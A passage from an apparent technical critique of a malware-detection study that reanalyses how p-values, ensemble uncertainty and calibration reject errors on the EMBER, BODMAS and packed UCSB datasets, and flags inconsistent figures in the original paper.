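| UCSB, trained on EMBER | Threshold | 8,326 | 31 | 163,449 | 49,478 |
| UCSB, trained on EMBER | P-values | 8,586 | 38 | 102,667 | 20,059 |

In all four tests, the p-values accepted more benign labels than the uncertainty scores did, with more errors among them, and fewer malicious labels, with fewer errors. A looser threshold for benign labels and a stricter one for malicious labels would have the same effect. Whether this helps depends on whether the errors are mostly among the benign or the malicious labels. With detectors trained on UCSB, the p-values accepted 167 errors in total, compared with 103, and 16,000 fewer correct predictions. With detectors trained on EMBER, most errors on UCSB were false alarms, so a stricter threshold for malicious labels removed many of them.

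The counts also show that the guarantee failed. The p-value rule rejected 12% of the correct predictions on EMBER, 26% on BODMAS and 50% on UCSB. If BODMAS had no dataset shift, as Yumlembam and colleagues believe, its rate should have stayed near 12%.

### Ensemble uncertainty as the measure

Yumlembam and colleagues propose using the uncertainty of ten neural networks as the non-conformity measure. They tried expected entropy, predictive entropy and mutual information. The next table compares these three scores with the probability, both when thresholded directly and when converted to p-values. The labels come from a blend of the ten networks with boosted trees, and each range spans the results for the three scores.

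| Rule | EMBER: errors accepted, of 1,496 | EMBER: coverage | BODMAS: errors accepted, of 1,276 | BODMAS: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 96 | 91% | 52 | 80% |
| Ensemble uncertainty threshold | 233 or more | 87% or less | 47–84 | 65–74% |
| P-values from probability | 106 | 88% | 20 | 75% |
| P-values from ensemble uncertainty | 264–274 | 81–82% | 35–36 | 65–67% |

On EMBER, both rules based on ensemble uncertainty accepted more than twice as many errors as the rules based on probability, and had lower coverage. On BODMAS, the p-values from probability accepted the fewest errors. They accepted 20 errors at 75% coverage, while the mutual information threshold, the closest match in coverage, accepted 84 at 74%.

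These results don't show that entropy is a worse measure than probability, because the ensemble scores leave out the boosted trees.

Suppose all ten networks give a file a 0.02 probability of malware and the trees give it 0.99. The blend is 0.505, so the detector labels the file malicious with almost maximum uncertainty. But the networks' predictive entropy is only 0.14 bits. A threshold of 0.2 bits on that entropy would accept the malicious label because the networks are confident that the file is benign.

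Calibration made the probability threshold better at rejecting errors. For the blend with ten networks, it cut the errors among accepted predictions on EMBER from 147 to 96, while coverage barely changed. Temperature scaling provably preserves the order in which a single model ranks files, but Yumlembam and colleagues calibrated the trees and the networks separately before averaging them, so calibration could change the order in the blend.

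They also report that calibration reduced accepted errors when they used p-values from probability, but the figures they quote are for plain thresholds. In their table of p-value results, accepted errors rose with calibration for detectors trained and tested on UCSB, from 124 to 167 for the blend with one network and from 156 to 338 for the blend with a prior network.

### The fall from 22.8% to 16% on packed files

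The abstract's main result comes from detectors trained on EMBER and tested on UCSB. The abstract reports that "incorrect acceptance", the share of a detector's errors that are accepted, fell from 22.8% with p-values computed from probability to 16% with p-values computed from ensemble uncertainty. For the blend with one network, 20,097 of 88,412 errors (22.7%) were accepted using p-values from probability.

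A defender would also want to know the error rate among accepted files, which depends on coverage. The table gives both, calculated from the published counts. Every detector is again a blend with boosted trees.

| Networks in the blend | Rule | Correct predictions accepted | Errors accepted | Coverage | Error rate on accepted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Probability threshold | 76.9% | 56.0% | 71.0% | 22.4% |
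| One | P-values from probability | 49.8% | 22.7% | 42.1% | 15.3% |
| Ten | Probability threshold | 73.9% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| Ten | Predictive entropy threshold | 41.2% | 24.2% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| Ten | Mutual information threshold | 55.4% | 35.9% | 49.9% | 20.3% |
| Prior network | Probability threshold | 82.6% | 52.5% | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Prior network | Predictive entropy threshold | 66.4% | 49.3% | 61.4% | 23.5% |

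Using p-values computed from probability, the detector accepted 42.1% of the files, and 15.3% of those labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's predictive entropy without p-values, it accepted fewer files (36.4%) and had a higher error rate (18.8%).

The abstract says that the ensemble p-values kept a "competitive" share of correct predictions but doesn't state that share or the coverage. Without those figures, the fall to 16% is hard to interpret, because any rule accepts fewer errors if it accepts fewer files. A defender could also cut the accepted errors to about 16% by using the p-values from probability and then rejecting a random 30% of the accepted files. The share of correct predictions accepted would then fall from 50% to 35%, so the ensemble p-values beat random rejection only if they accepted more than about 35% of the correct predictions.

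None of the rules in the table detected errors well on the packed files. If ties count as half, their decisions have failure AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the probability threshold on EMBER.

The blend with ten networks labelled 84% of the benign UCSB files malicious, perhaps because it had learned to associate packing with malware. Legitimate companies also pack programs to protect their code. As a result, 98% of the errors were false alarms, so a lower error percentage mainly means that the defender blocks less legitimate software.

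The ensemble's uncertainty did worse than the probability at rejecting wrong benign labels. The blend labelled 2,000 malicious files benign. The probability threshold accepted 23 of those labels, the predictive entropy threshold 89 and the mutual information threshold 159.

The reported F1 score for this test is also wrong. Yumlembam and colleagues give a precision of 98.41%, a recall of 71.22% and an F1 of 72.16%, but that precision and recall imply an F1 of 82.6%. The reported accuracy is also 72.16%, so the F1 may be a copying error. The precision and recall also appear to be swapped, since the counts give a precision of 70.8% and a recall of 99.0%. The corrected F1 is still poor for this collection, because two thirds of the files are malicious and labelling every file malicious would score 80.5%.

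### The prior network

The UCSB results only partly support Yumlembam and colleagues' conclusion that the ensemble works better than the prior network under dataset shift. The prior network's predictive entropy accepted 49.3% of the errors, twice the ensemble's 24.2%, but it also accepted far more correct predictions. The two scores had similarly weak failure AUROCs, about 0.59 and 0.58.

With a probability threshold, the blend with the prior network did slightly better than the blend with the ensemble. It had a lower error rate on accepted files (20.9% compared with 21.7%) and higher coverage. Before rejection, it missed about five times as much malware (10,475 files compared with 2,000), but the threshold rejected all but 52 of those predictions.

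On EMBER, the prior network's predictive entropy accepted 443 of 2,021 errors (22%), compared with the ensemble's 233 of 1,496 (16%). The size of this difference is uncertain because the results for the prior network are inconsistent. The same calibrated blend has 2,021 errors in the table of uncertainty thresholds, 2,227 in the table of p-values and 4,149 in the table of probability thresholds. The reported accuracy of 98.66% fits only the count of 4,149.
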